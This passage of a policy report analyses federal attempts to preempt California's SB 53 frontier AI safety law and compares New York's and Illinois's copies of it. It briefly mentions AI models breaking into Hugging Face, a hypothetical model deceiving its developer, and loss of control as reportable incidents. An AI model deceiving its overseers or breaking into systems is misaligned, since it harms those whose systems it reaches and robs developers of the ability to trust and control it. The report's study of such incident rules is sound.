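The order's BEAD provision does not cover the $1.42 billion, because that money pays for networks. But the money came with a condition on state law that shows how the NTIA might write one for AI. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) describes "Condition 50," which the agency added to BEAD's terms in November 2025. A state that takes the money must agree that for 14 years it will not enforce its rules on broadband prices and net neutrality (equal treatment of all internet traffic). The promise covers all in-state business of every internet provider that receives BEAD money, and it extends to laws the state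 has not yet passed.

Amazon and SpaceX are both due to receive some of California's broadband money, and both also develop AI models. The condition concerns only broadband rules, so it does not protect them from SB 53. But a version for AI would need little redrafting. The state would promise not to enforce SB 53 against developers while the grant lasted.

California's utility regulators cleared the way for the grant in September. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, said Newsom could still stop officials from signing while he reviewed the terms, according to *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband* (Johnson, 2026). Feld's group estimated that the condition could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, about 11 times the grant. This is an advocacy group's upper estimate, but a much lower cost would still exceed the grant.

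Newsom still accepted California's BEAD award in early November, making it the last state to do so, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. At the same time, the state challenged the conditions and said it would stand behind its net neutrality law. According to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, it also wants to keep its "carrier of last resort" rules, which make certain phone companies offer basic service to anyone in their territory who asks.

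This is the best available evidence of how California would react to an AI condition. The state accepted money that would connect 270,000 homes and businesses, but it also kept its laws. It has less than a third as much money at stake over SB 53, so it has even less reason to give in. Signing the agreement did create a legal risk, however. If California enforces the net neutrality law against a company with BEAD money, the NTIA could try to recover the grant, and a judge might hold the state to its agreement. Refusing an AI condition from the start would be legally safer, and California could afford to lose the $440 million.

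### Whether the NTIA could lawfully withhold the money

Bullock says nobody knows, though he gives the states at least a decent chance. Their simplest argument is that Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD's money and did not authorize the NTIA to withhold a state's share to advance an unrelated policy. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have avoided this problem because Congress itself would have imposed the condition. It would also have put money at risk only for states that chose to accept a share of an extra $500 million.

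The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2018. In his first term, Trump had ordered officials to cut off grants to cities and counties that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, and San Francisco sued. The court held that a president may not withhold money without authority from Congress. Trump's earlier order told officials to act only as far as the law allowed, but the court did not think this phrase made the order lawful. The December 2025 order contains a similar phrase about BEAD.

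California could also invoke the Constitution's Spending Clause, which lets Congress attach conditions, within limits, to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not amount to compulsion. In 2012, it found that Congress had unlawfully compelled states by threatening to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which could have been more than 10 percent of the state's budget, if the state refused to expand the program.

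California would have strong arguments about both clarity and the purpose of the funding. Congress did not mention AI regulation as a condition of BEAD money in 2021. Trump asserts in the order that "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that will run on them. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because it is difficult to see how transparency rules for AI companies could prevent companies from laying cable.

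Compulsion is a harder argument for California to make. Bullock thinks the BEAD threat is arguably coercive for states in general, but California would lose 0.14 percent of its budget, which is much closer to the highway case than to the Medicaid one. The small loss makes the threat easier to defend in court.

The closest recent precedent comes from Rhode Island. After another executive order, this one against "sanctuary" jurisdictions, the Transportation Department required everyone who received its grants to help enforce federal immigration law. California and other states sued and won a preliminary injunction. In November 2025 the federal trial court there ruled that the conditions were unlawful for three reasons:

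- the department had no authority for them under the laws that created the grants;
- they were "arbitrary and capricious," which violates the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions;
- they violated the Spending Clause.

When Bullock wrote in December 2025, it was uncertain whether the ruling would survive an appeal. Even if it does, a trial court's decision does not bind judges elsewhere, and the BEAD statute protects the government far better than the transport laws did. Section 1702(o) of title 47 of the US Code exempts the NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the second argument would probably be unavailable. Section 1702(n) also requires courts to uphold a BEAD decision unless it resulted from something like corruption, fraud or misconduct, and it allows only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., to hear the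 case. The Ninth Circuit's 2018 decision does not bind that court.

California may be able to avoid these limits on judicial review. Courts sometimes hold that a suit accusing an agency of exceeding its powers does not arise "under" the statute the agency was applying, so the statute's limits do not apply. If a judge agreed, California could sue in its own state, where Ninth Circuit precedent applies, and would not have to prove corruption. Bullock warns that this exception is narrow.

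Delay would hurt the states even if they eventually won, and the prospect of waiting years for the money might discourage some from passing AI laws. California has already faced delay. By late June the NTIA had approved the building plans of every state except California and Illinois. Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, told Roth she found it hard to believe that two of the most Democratic states had come last by chance. Roth denied holding California to a different standard, and the NTIA approved both plans in August.

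### Other federal grants

The order's instruction to review other grants concerns much more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary, meaning that agencies have some choice over who receives it. If California gets a share in proportion to its population, roughly 11.5 percent, its part of the first $250 billion would be:

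$250 billion × 0.115 ≈ $29 billion

That would be about 9 percent of the state budget, but no agency could withhold anywhere near all of it. The money is spread over many programs, each with its own statute, and Congress did not create any of them to discourage AI regulation. Bullock expects most to be safe for that reason. California is exposed where a few statutes may give an agency enough discretion to refuse a grant for almost any reason, and where some technology grants may have a real connection with AI policy. The state would also have better legal grounds for a challenge than in a BEAD case, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to most grant decisions.

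No agency is publicly known to have taken a discretionary grant away from California over SB 53.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

Bullock assumes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are among the state laws that the FCC's proposed disclosure standard is meant to preempt.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr has 90 days to open the proceeding, starting when Commerce publishes its list. The sequence makes some sense, since the FCC could see from the list which state disclosure laws the administration objects to. If Commerce published the list on December 15, 2026, Carr would have until March 15, 2027 to open the proceeding. The commission would then normally propose a rule, collect comments, vote and defend the result in court. SB 53 would stay in force throughout unless a judge blocked it. The order does not forbid Carr from starting early, but there is no sign that he has.

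To preempt SB 53, the FCC would need power from Congress to regulate what AI developers disclose. Carr said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act, the 1934 law that governs it, provides that power. However, the act covers telecommunications services, which carry information without changing it, and a chatbot produces new information. People reach chatbots over networks that the FCC may regulate, but they also reach their banks that way, and the FCC isn't thought to have power over banking.

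Courts would have been more likely to accept an ambitious reading of the act a decade ago, when judges often deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. It has also developed the "major questions" doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Control over the AI industry's disclosures would surely be such a power.

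Lawrence Spiwak wants federal law to override state AI laws, but he doubts that the FCC can do it. In a paper that Bullock quotes, he reviews the precedents, finds it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed, and calls the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Feld, who opposes the administration over BEAD, reached essentially the same conclusion about the FCC.

The FCC has already lost a similar case. When it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also barred states from adopting replacements. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that ban in 2019, ruling that an agency without power to regulate a subject cannot stop states from regulating it. California's net neutrality law survived, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit declined to block it. The NTIA is now trying to suspend that law through Condition 50. The administration turned to a grant condition after the FCC's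 preemption failed, and it might do the same with AI.

Carr's FCC is willing to override California when it has a firmer basis. In October 2026 it was circulating an order to preempt the state's rules on retiring old copper telephone lines, a step AT&T had requested, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*. The FCC has traditionally regulated telephone networks. This suggests that its inaction on AI is due more to doubts about its authority, or to the missing Commerce list, than to respect for California's laws.

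Even if the courts let the FCC regulate AI disclosures, its standard would have to cap what states can require in order to preempt SB 53, because a company can usually satisfy both a short federal form and a longer Californian one. Such a cap could displace SB 53's frameworks, transparency reports and perhaps its incident reports. The whistleblower protections would have a good chance of surviving because they are not disclosure rules. A voluntary standard would preempt nothing, though OES could accept a strict enough one as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules.

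### The FTC's statement on deception

The FTC has gone further than the other agencies, but on a different subject from SB 53. Its nine-page proposed policy statement of July 1, 2026 concerns the answers that AI systems give. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the agency's earlier AI work mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

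Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's blog post, explains that, in the FTC's view, a company may break the law if it secretly steers a system toward its own objectives, including ideological ones, and away from what users asked for or reasonably expect. Honest mistakes do not count. The FTC uses Colorado as an example of how state law can affect accuracy. A company that fears liability for "disparate impact," an unintended difference in outcomes between groups, may make its system less accurate to avoid it. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC concludes that federal law preempts such a state law to the extent that the two conflict.

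The theory is hard to apply even to Colorado. Under the FTC's own precedents, a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. A company that tells its users what it is doing does not mislead them, and the proposal allows for such disclosure. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that a developer could comply with both federal and state law by disclosing, clearly and persistently, that its system puts compliance with the state law ahead of accuracy. If so, the FTC cannot rely on the simplest kind of conflict, in which obeying one law means breaking the other.

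As far as Bullock can tell, the FTC has never used its power to police deceptive practices to preempt a state's civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the agency took almost the opposite position, issuing guidance suggesting that selling a racially biased algorithm could itself be an unfair or deceptive practice.

Colorado had already replaced the act by the time the proposal appeared. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that some observers had assumed the FTC would quietly drop the idea. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* describes the revised law as the target. However, the FTC's example depended on a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the revised law no longer contains.

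Civil liberties groups criticized the proposal when the FTC asked for comments. The ACLU (2026) called it "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law regulation of AI." The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC was exceeding its powers under Section 5 and could not displace state laws that Congress had left in place. It also argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. This charge is awkward for the administration because its ally in the Denver case, xAI, accuses Colorado of interfering with an AI company's speech.

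This is hard to apply to SB 53, which does not tell developers what their models should say. The closest thing to a conflict would be a safeguard, promised in a company's framework, that makes a model refuse certain requests, such as one for nerve agent instructions. A refusal is not a false answer, though some might call it a departure from what the user asked for. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their approach to such safeguards, which provides some of the disclosure that, on the FTC's theory, prevents deception.

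SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also consistent with the FTC Act. The FTC has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could treat broken safety promises the same way. A developer that lied about following its framework might violate both laws.

The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement as of early December 2026. Adoption would not by itself preempt any state law, because a policy statement gives an agency's view and lacks the force of a regulation. The statement would mainly be useful in court, where xAI could cite it against Colorado if the company revives its case there. It would offer little support for a challenge to SB 53.

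## SB 53 as a national standard: Wiener's case and the laws of New York and Illinois

On February 9, 2026, two months after Trump signed the December order, Scott Wiener defended SB 53 at State of the Net, an internet policy conference in Washington. He said it was "absurd" and "actually outrageous" for the federal government both to leave AI unregulated and to forbid the states to regulate it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

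Wiener based his case on Congress's record. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* reports that he pointed to Congress's failure to pass a privacy law, net neutrality legislation or rules to protect minors on social media. He also complained that the proposed bans on state AI laws were so broad that they would have blocked laws against deepfake revenge porn, though he doubted that their supporters intended this. The example was awkward because deepfakes are one AI problem Congress has addressed, through the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. No comparable federal law covers the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

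Wiener said that making SB 53 a good national standard "doesn't mean it'll be the only AI safety standard," and that lawmakers should keep revising their rules as AI changes. His proposal was therefore closer to a federal floor than a ceiling.

Wiener also rejected the charge that the act lets companies "grade their own homework" because they write the safety frameworks they must follow. He answered that the public and outside experts do the grading, since anyone can read the frameworks and see which companies have good protocols, "cruddy" ones or none. The Midas Project had done much the same a few days earlier, when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. But outsiders can judge only what companies publish, which excludes the confidential reports to OES, and a well-written framework does not prove that the company follows it.

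Wiener admitted that SB 53 did not contain everything one might want, and said it was too soon to judge its success. He predicted that the outside audits California had dropped could return under its next governor. Five months later, Illinois required such audits, ahead of California.

### How New York and Illinois followed California

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was quite different from SB 53. Reason Foundation noted that the early version covered models that cost about $100 million to train and some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. It would also have given the state attorney general access to unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

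Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one that copies long passages of SB 53. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the original, has since agreed with Wiener that Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047.

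Illinois was next, with Governor JB Pritzker signing the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. The act also follows California's wording closely, but adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, which passed with broad bipartisan support. OpenAI had therefore accepted compulsory audits in one state before its models broke into Hugging Face and it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

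| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred | Same as New York |
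| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
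| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |

Some of the requirements that New York and Illinois added come from SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed. ZwillGen lists annual outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports among the SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out. Both states have restored the deadline, and Illinois has also restored the audits.

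### What the Illinois audit adds

From 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings.

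The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict how the auditor handles sensitive material, for example by requiring the auditor to read it on the premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls such audits crucial because they test companies against their own commitments.

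Illinois's audit requirement largely answers the criticism that companies judge their own compliance. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had only public documents to work from, whereas an auditor could have asked to see the company's records. Illinois's audits will also start earlier than California's would have, since the audit requirement that the legislature cut from SB 53 would have begun in 2030.

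The auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may expose a badly run safety program, but the act doesn't require the company to adopt stricter tests in response. A company also chooses its own auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient even if no payment depends on the result.

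### Do three similar laws make a patchwork?

Lawyers disagree about whether the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have effectively set "a de facto national compliance standard," and Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the result essentially a national framework. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), see the Illinois act as part of "an emerging patchwork."

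The statutes mostly support the first description. All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds, define catastrophic risk in practically the same way, and require a company's framework to address the same ten subjects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require "identical." That is slightly too strong, because New York requires each company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A vague framework would be easier to challenge in New York, but a company could write one document with New York's level of detail and use it in all three states.

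Incident reports would work similarly. Suppose a developer learns at noon on June 1, 2027 that one of its models has deceived it in a way that all three states require it to report. It must report to New York and Illinois by noon on June 4 and to California by June 16. The contents are nearly the same and no state forbids anything that another requires, so the company could write one report and send it to all three by the earliest deadline.

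What accumulates is the number of agencies, fees and penalties. If the developer instead concealed three such incidents, and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum penalties would be:

- California: 3 × $1 million = $3 million
- New York: $1 million + 2 × $3 million = $7 million
- Illinois: $1 million + 2 × $3 million = $7 million

The $17 million total would be 3.4 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million. This is a real cost of having three laws, although a company can avoid it by reporting the incidents.

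The laws differ more in ways that could matter later. New York's new office can write regulations, and it may consider requiring more disclosure, such as information about what happened after an incident. California's OES has no such general power. Two companies with identical frameworks in 2027 could therefore face different demands from New York by 2029, even without new legislation. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and to name their major owners. For a privately held company, that includes anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

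State laws can differ even where their definitions were copied. The California and New York definitions include companies that intend to pass the computing threshold. Illinois left out the words about intention, so it's less clear whether its law covers a company from the first day of training or only after it passes the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which examined state, international and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found an imperfect consensus. It warned that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

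Reason Foundation warned that compliance would become much harder if five or ten more states adopted their own definitions, and cited a Michigan bill with no computing threshold. New York has since removed its main differences from California. This is evidence that states can coordinate without Congress, but Michigan and other states may not do the same.

The case against the patchwork claim is also limited to frontier safety. The White House's count of more than 1,000 state AI bills includes rules on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes, which SB 53's success as a model does not harmonize. *Patchwork or Consensus*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reviewed the state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for federal law. But even if states agree on what the public wants, companies could still face different paperwork in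 each one.

### Laws designed to give way to a federal standard

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. This supports Wiener's claim that states are filling a gap, because they have arranged in advance to step back, at least partly, if the federal government acts.

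The terms differ, however. California lets a federal standard replace only its incident-reporting rules. New York does too, but still requires a copy of each report that the company sends to federal authorities. Illinois lets a company count meeting a designated federal standard toward compliance with the whole act, but only if that standard requires independent audits.

If Congress adopted a 72-hour reporting rule without audits, California and New York could both accept it as a substitute, but Illinois could not. A developer would then report to the federal government, send New York a copy, and still file separately in Illinois. Some duplication would remain despite the clauses meant to prevent it, unless Congress matched the strictest state's requirements or overrode them.

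### Whether one state should set the rules

The most principled objection to Wiener's proposal is that individual states shouldn't set AI policy for the whole country, even if every state law were identical. In his testimony at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads," Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Supporters of state regulation often call states laboratories, where one can try a policy and others can learn from it. Thierer answered that a state's experiment doesn't stay within its borders when a company must follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere.

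The audit required by Illinois, for example, will examine decisions that affect users in Texas and Florida, because a company has one safety program for a model. Voters in those states had no say in the requirement. The more closely other states copy California, the more the result resembles a national law that Congress did not pass.

Wiener's allies can reply that New York and Illinois made their own choices. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), though only about a fifth of Americans live there. The estimate helps explain why companies will comply nationwide, but it also supports Thierer's point about unequal influence.

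A second objection is that differing state laws create a practical burden. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed in Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares state AI rules to the tolls that once slowed ships on the Rhine, and calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem." In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI framework would help only if it replaced state laws. He says a regulatory patchwork proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies.

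The tollbooth comparison fits SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modeled on it rather poorly. There are only three such laws, they require nearly the same documents, and their main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The comparison would fit better if many other states added their own registration fees and audits.

Some Democrats also prefer federal rules. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the Hugging Face break-in. A national institute could hire specialists whom three state agencies would otherwise compete for. But Khanna was already asking California to wait for better rules in 2024, and the institute he wants still does not regulate anyone. Thierer's argument has the same weakness. He shows that Congress should set national policy, and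 Wiener would probably agree, but he doesn't explain why states should do nothing while Congress fails to act.

### Whether SB 53 is strong enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made the opposite criticism in November 2025, that SB 53 requires too little to become the national rule. It objected that the act requires no outside audits and sets no minimum standard of safety. Under the act, a company could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

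ARI offered New York's original RAISE Act as a better model because it required safety protocols to be reasonable. Four months later, New York dropped that requirement and adopted California's approach. According to MultiState, the final version also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. SB 53 has therefore given Illinois a base to build on and New York a milder alternative to its own bill.

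New York and Illinois also copied the act's mistakes. Both use California's list of critical safety incidents almost word for word, so if OES was right that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, their laws would not have required a report either. Pritzker signed the Illinois act ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack, too early for legislators to learn from it. All three states also use the same computing threshold, which many of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below. New York may be able to ask for more information by regulation, but changing the incident list or the threshold would almost certainly require new legislation in each state.

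These weaknesses matter much more if SB 53 becomes a national standard that states cannot exceed. It would then abolish the Illinois audits, lengthen the 72-hour deadline to 15 days, and stop New York from adding disclosure rules and California from fixing its own definition of an incident. If states could still set stricter rules, SB 53 would extend basic disclosure duties to developers in every state and leave the Illinois audits in place. Bullock (2026) draws a similar distinction about one federal bill in *Congress Should Do Something*. He considers its safety rules the best yet proposed at the federal level, but thinks it preempts state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written.

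Many supporters of SB 53 see it as a beginning. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. Arguing from a market-oriented position, AEI similarly described mandated transparency as the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi and others add that federal policymakers can learn from California's experience. That chance to learn is the most persuasive argument for using SB 53 as a model. It is also a strong argument against a federal ceiling on state rules, since Congress would be fixing the rules in place just as the first evidence arrived.

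### Wiener after the summer of 2026

In February, Wiener said he did not plan to introduce AI legislation that year. On September 3, he joined Bores and other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down AI development, a much bigger demand than disclosure.

He also claimed vindication for SB 1047. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. That seems fair for audits at least, since Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028 and the discussion in California has returned to where it was before the veto.

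Wiener supports a slowdown but not the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He argued that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and alter countless open models, many of them developed abroad. This is a reason to doubt that a pause would stop AI development everywhere, but a slowdown would not reach those models either, so the argument does not really explain his preference. A more likely explanation is that a slowdown is easier to combine with his long-standing claim to favor both innovation and safety.

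Wiener was running for Congress at the time, and AI safety had become one of his campaign themes. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than the companies themselves, supported him with hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for slower development, and Wiener's call for a slowdown fits the bill he wrote in 2024, before the campaign. Critics might see a conflict of interest in the employees' support, though these facts weaken that case.

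Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded on November 4, and Pelosi leaves the seat in January 2027 (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026). Wiener will join the House the same month the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and he will have a vote on whether Congress should override them.

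## Bills in Congress that would override SB 53

Congress, which Wiener will join, is the only body that could clearly override his law, SB 53. Anyone who sues over SB 53 must persuade a judge that the Constitution forbids it, and a federal agency would need a power that Congress has probably never granted. Congress can override the law by passing a statute, because training and selling AI models is interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. It can also override state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

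Under the Constitution, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court relied on that limit in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) when it struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. California could cite the case against a bare federal ban on state AI laws, but it probably wouldn't save SB 53. The Court also accepted that a clause addressed to the states can be valid if it really gives companies a right to operate free of state rules, as the law that deregulated airlines did.

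### The moratorium and the defense bill

The first attempt came in May 2025, before SB 53 was law, when the House passed Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by a single vote. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern money, so Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. California could then have kept its AI laws by turning down the extra money.

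Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz, then turned against it and helped lead the effort to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for software buyers. The margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption, because the deal had already collapsed and senators who favored a ban, including Cruz, voted to drop it. A week after the vote, Wiener added the main safety duties to SB 53.

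Republicans tried again that November, six weeks before SB 53 was to take effect. They used the annual defense bill, to which lawmakers attach unrelated measures because Congress always passes it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, objected to overriding the states, and the House passed the bill in December without such a clause. Trump signed the December order the next day.

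The moratorium would have removed state rules without creating federal ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that this would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy to fall back on. Supporters of preemption had no good answer to this objection until they began drafting federal rules.

### The proposals of March 2026

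On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that the December order had called for. AI Tool Briefing describes them as four pages of policy direction with no enforcement mechanism. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models, which it considered an inherently interstate activity, but to let them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. The proposed limit on regulating development threatened SB 53 because much of the act concerns what companies do before they release a model.

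Blackburn had published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days earlier. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI developers and repealed Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It would also have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 covers almost exactly that subject, so California would have had little room to argue that the law's requirements for frameworks and incident reports survived. But the bill took on so many separate disputes that it had little chance of passing whole, and Congress does not appear to have acted on it.

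### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft. According to LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support the bill. In a joint op-ed summarized in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two cited the need for uniform rules as one of their reasons.

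The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would free companies from state rules on model development for three years. In return, the largest companies would accept federal duties stricter than California's. The draft keeps SB 53's computing threshold, its $500 million revenue threshold and the subjects that a framework must cover. It exempts frontier developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less, whereas SB 53 sets no minimum revenue for frontier developers.

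The biggest addition is an outside audit every six months. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license the auditors, and a large frontier developer would have to give them access to its unredacted records, systems and staff. Unlike auditors in Illinois, who check only whether a company follows the law and its own framework, these auditors would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

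The draft's test for "good enough" is weaker than it sounds. A company must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. Suppose that a model promised $500 billion in benefits and carried a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be:

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The benefits are five times as large, so the model might pass. Most people would probably want a lower risk, and those who bear it may not be the ones who benefit. The auditors would also send their reports to the government in confidence, while Illinois requires companies to publish a redacted copy. The draft gives licensed auditors immunity from lawsuits over a disaster unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so they have less reason to be careful.

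The draft's rules on incidents are better than SB 53's. A developer must report any loss of control over a frontier model, any failure of its safeguards and any theft of its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which happened the following month, within 15 days of discovering it. The draft also counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation, while SB 53 leaves open how to count them.

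State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident and audit reports. They could also sue for the federal penalties, unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violations. California would lose part of its own law but gain the power to enforce a federal one, and Bonta could see audits that he has no right to see now.

Preemption would start when the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, SB 53's framework duty could lapse that day, and the federal one might not apply until March 1, 2028. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but for up to a year they could break those commitments without violating either law. The federal audit and disclosure duties would expire with the preemption clause on March 1, 2030, unless Congress renewed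 them. California could presumably then enforce SB 53 again if it had not repealed it.

### What would happen to each duty in SB 53

Section 121 of the draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that states would keep their generally applicable laws, common law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

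Some of SB 53's duties cover a model both before and after its release. The framework duty would be affected most, because a framework mainly describes how a company tests a model and decides whether to deploy it. California could argue that it only asks companies to describe their own methods, but SB 53 also makes them follow those methods, which looks like regulating development. At best, the state might keep the parts of the framework that concern models already on the market, such as incident response.

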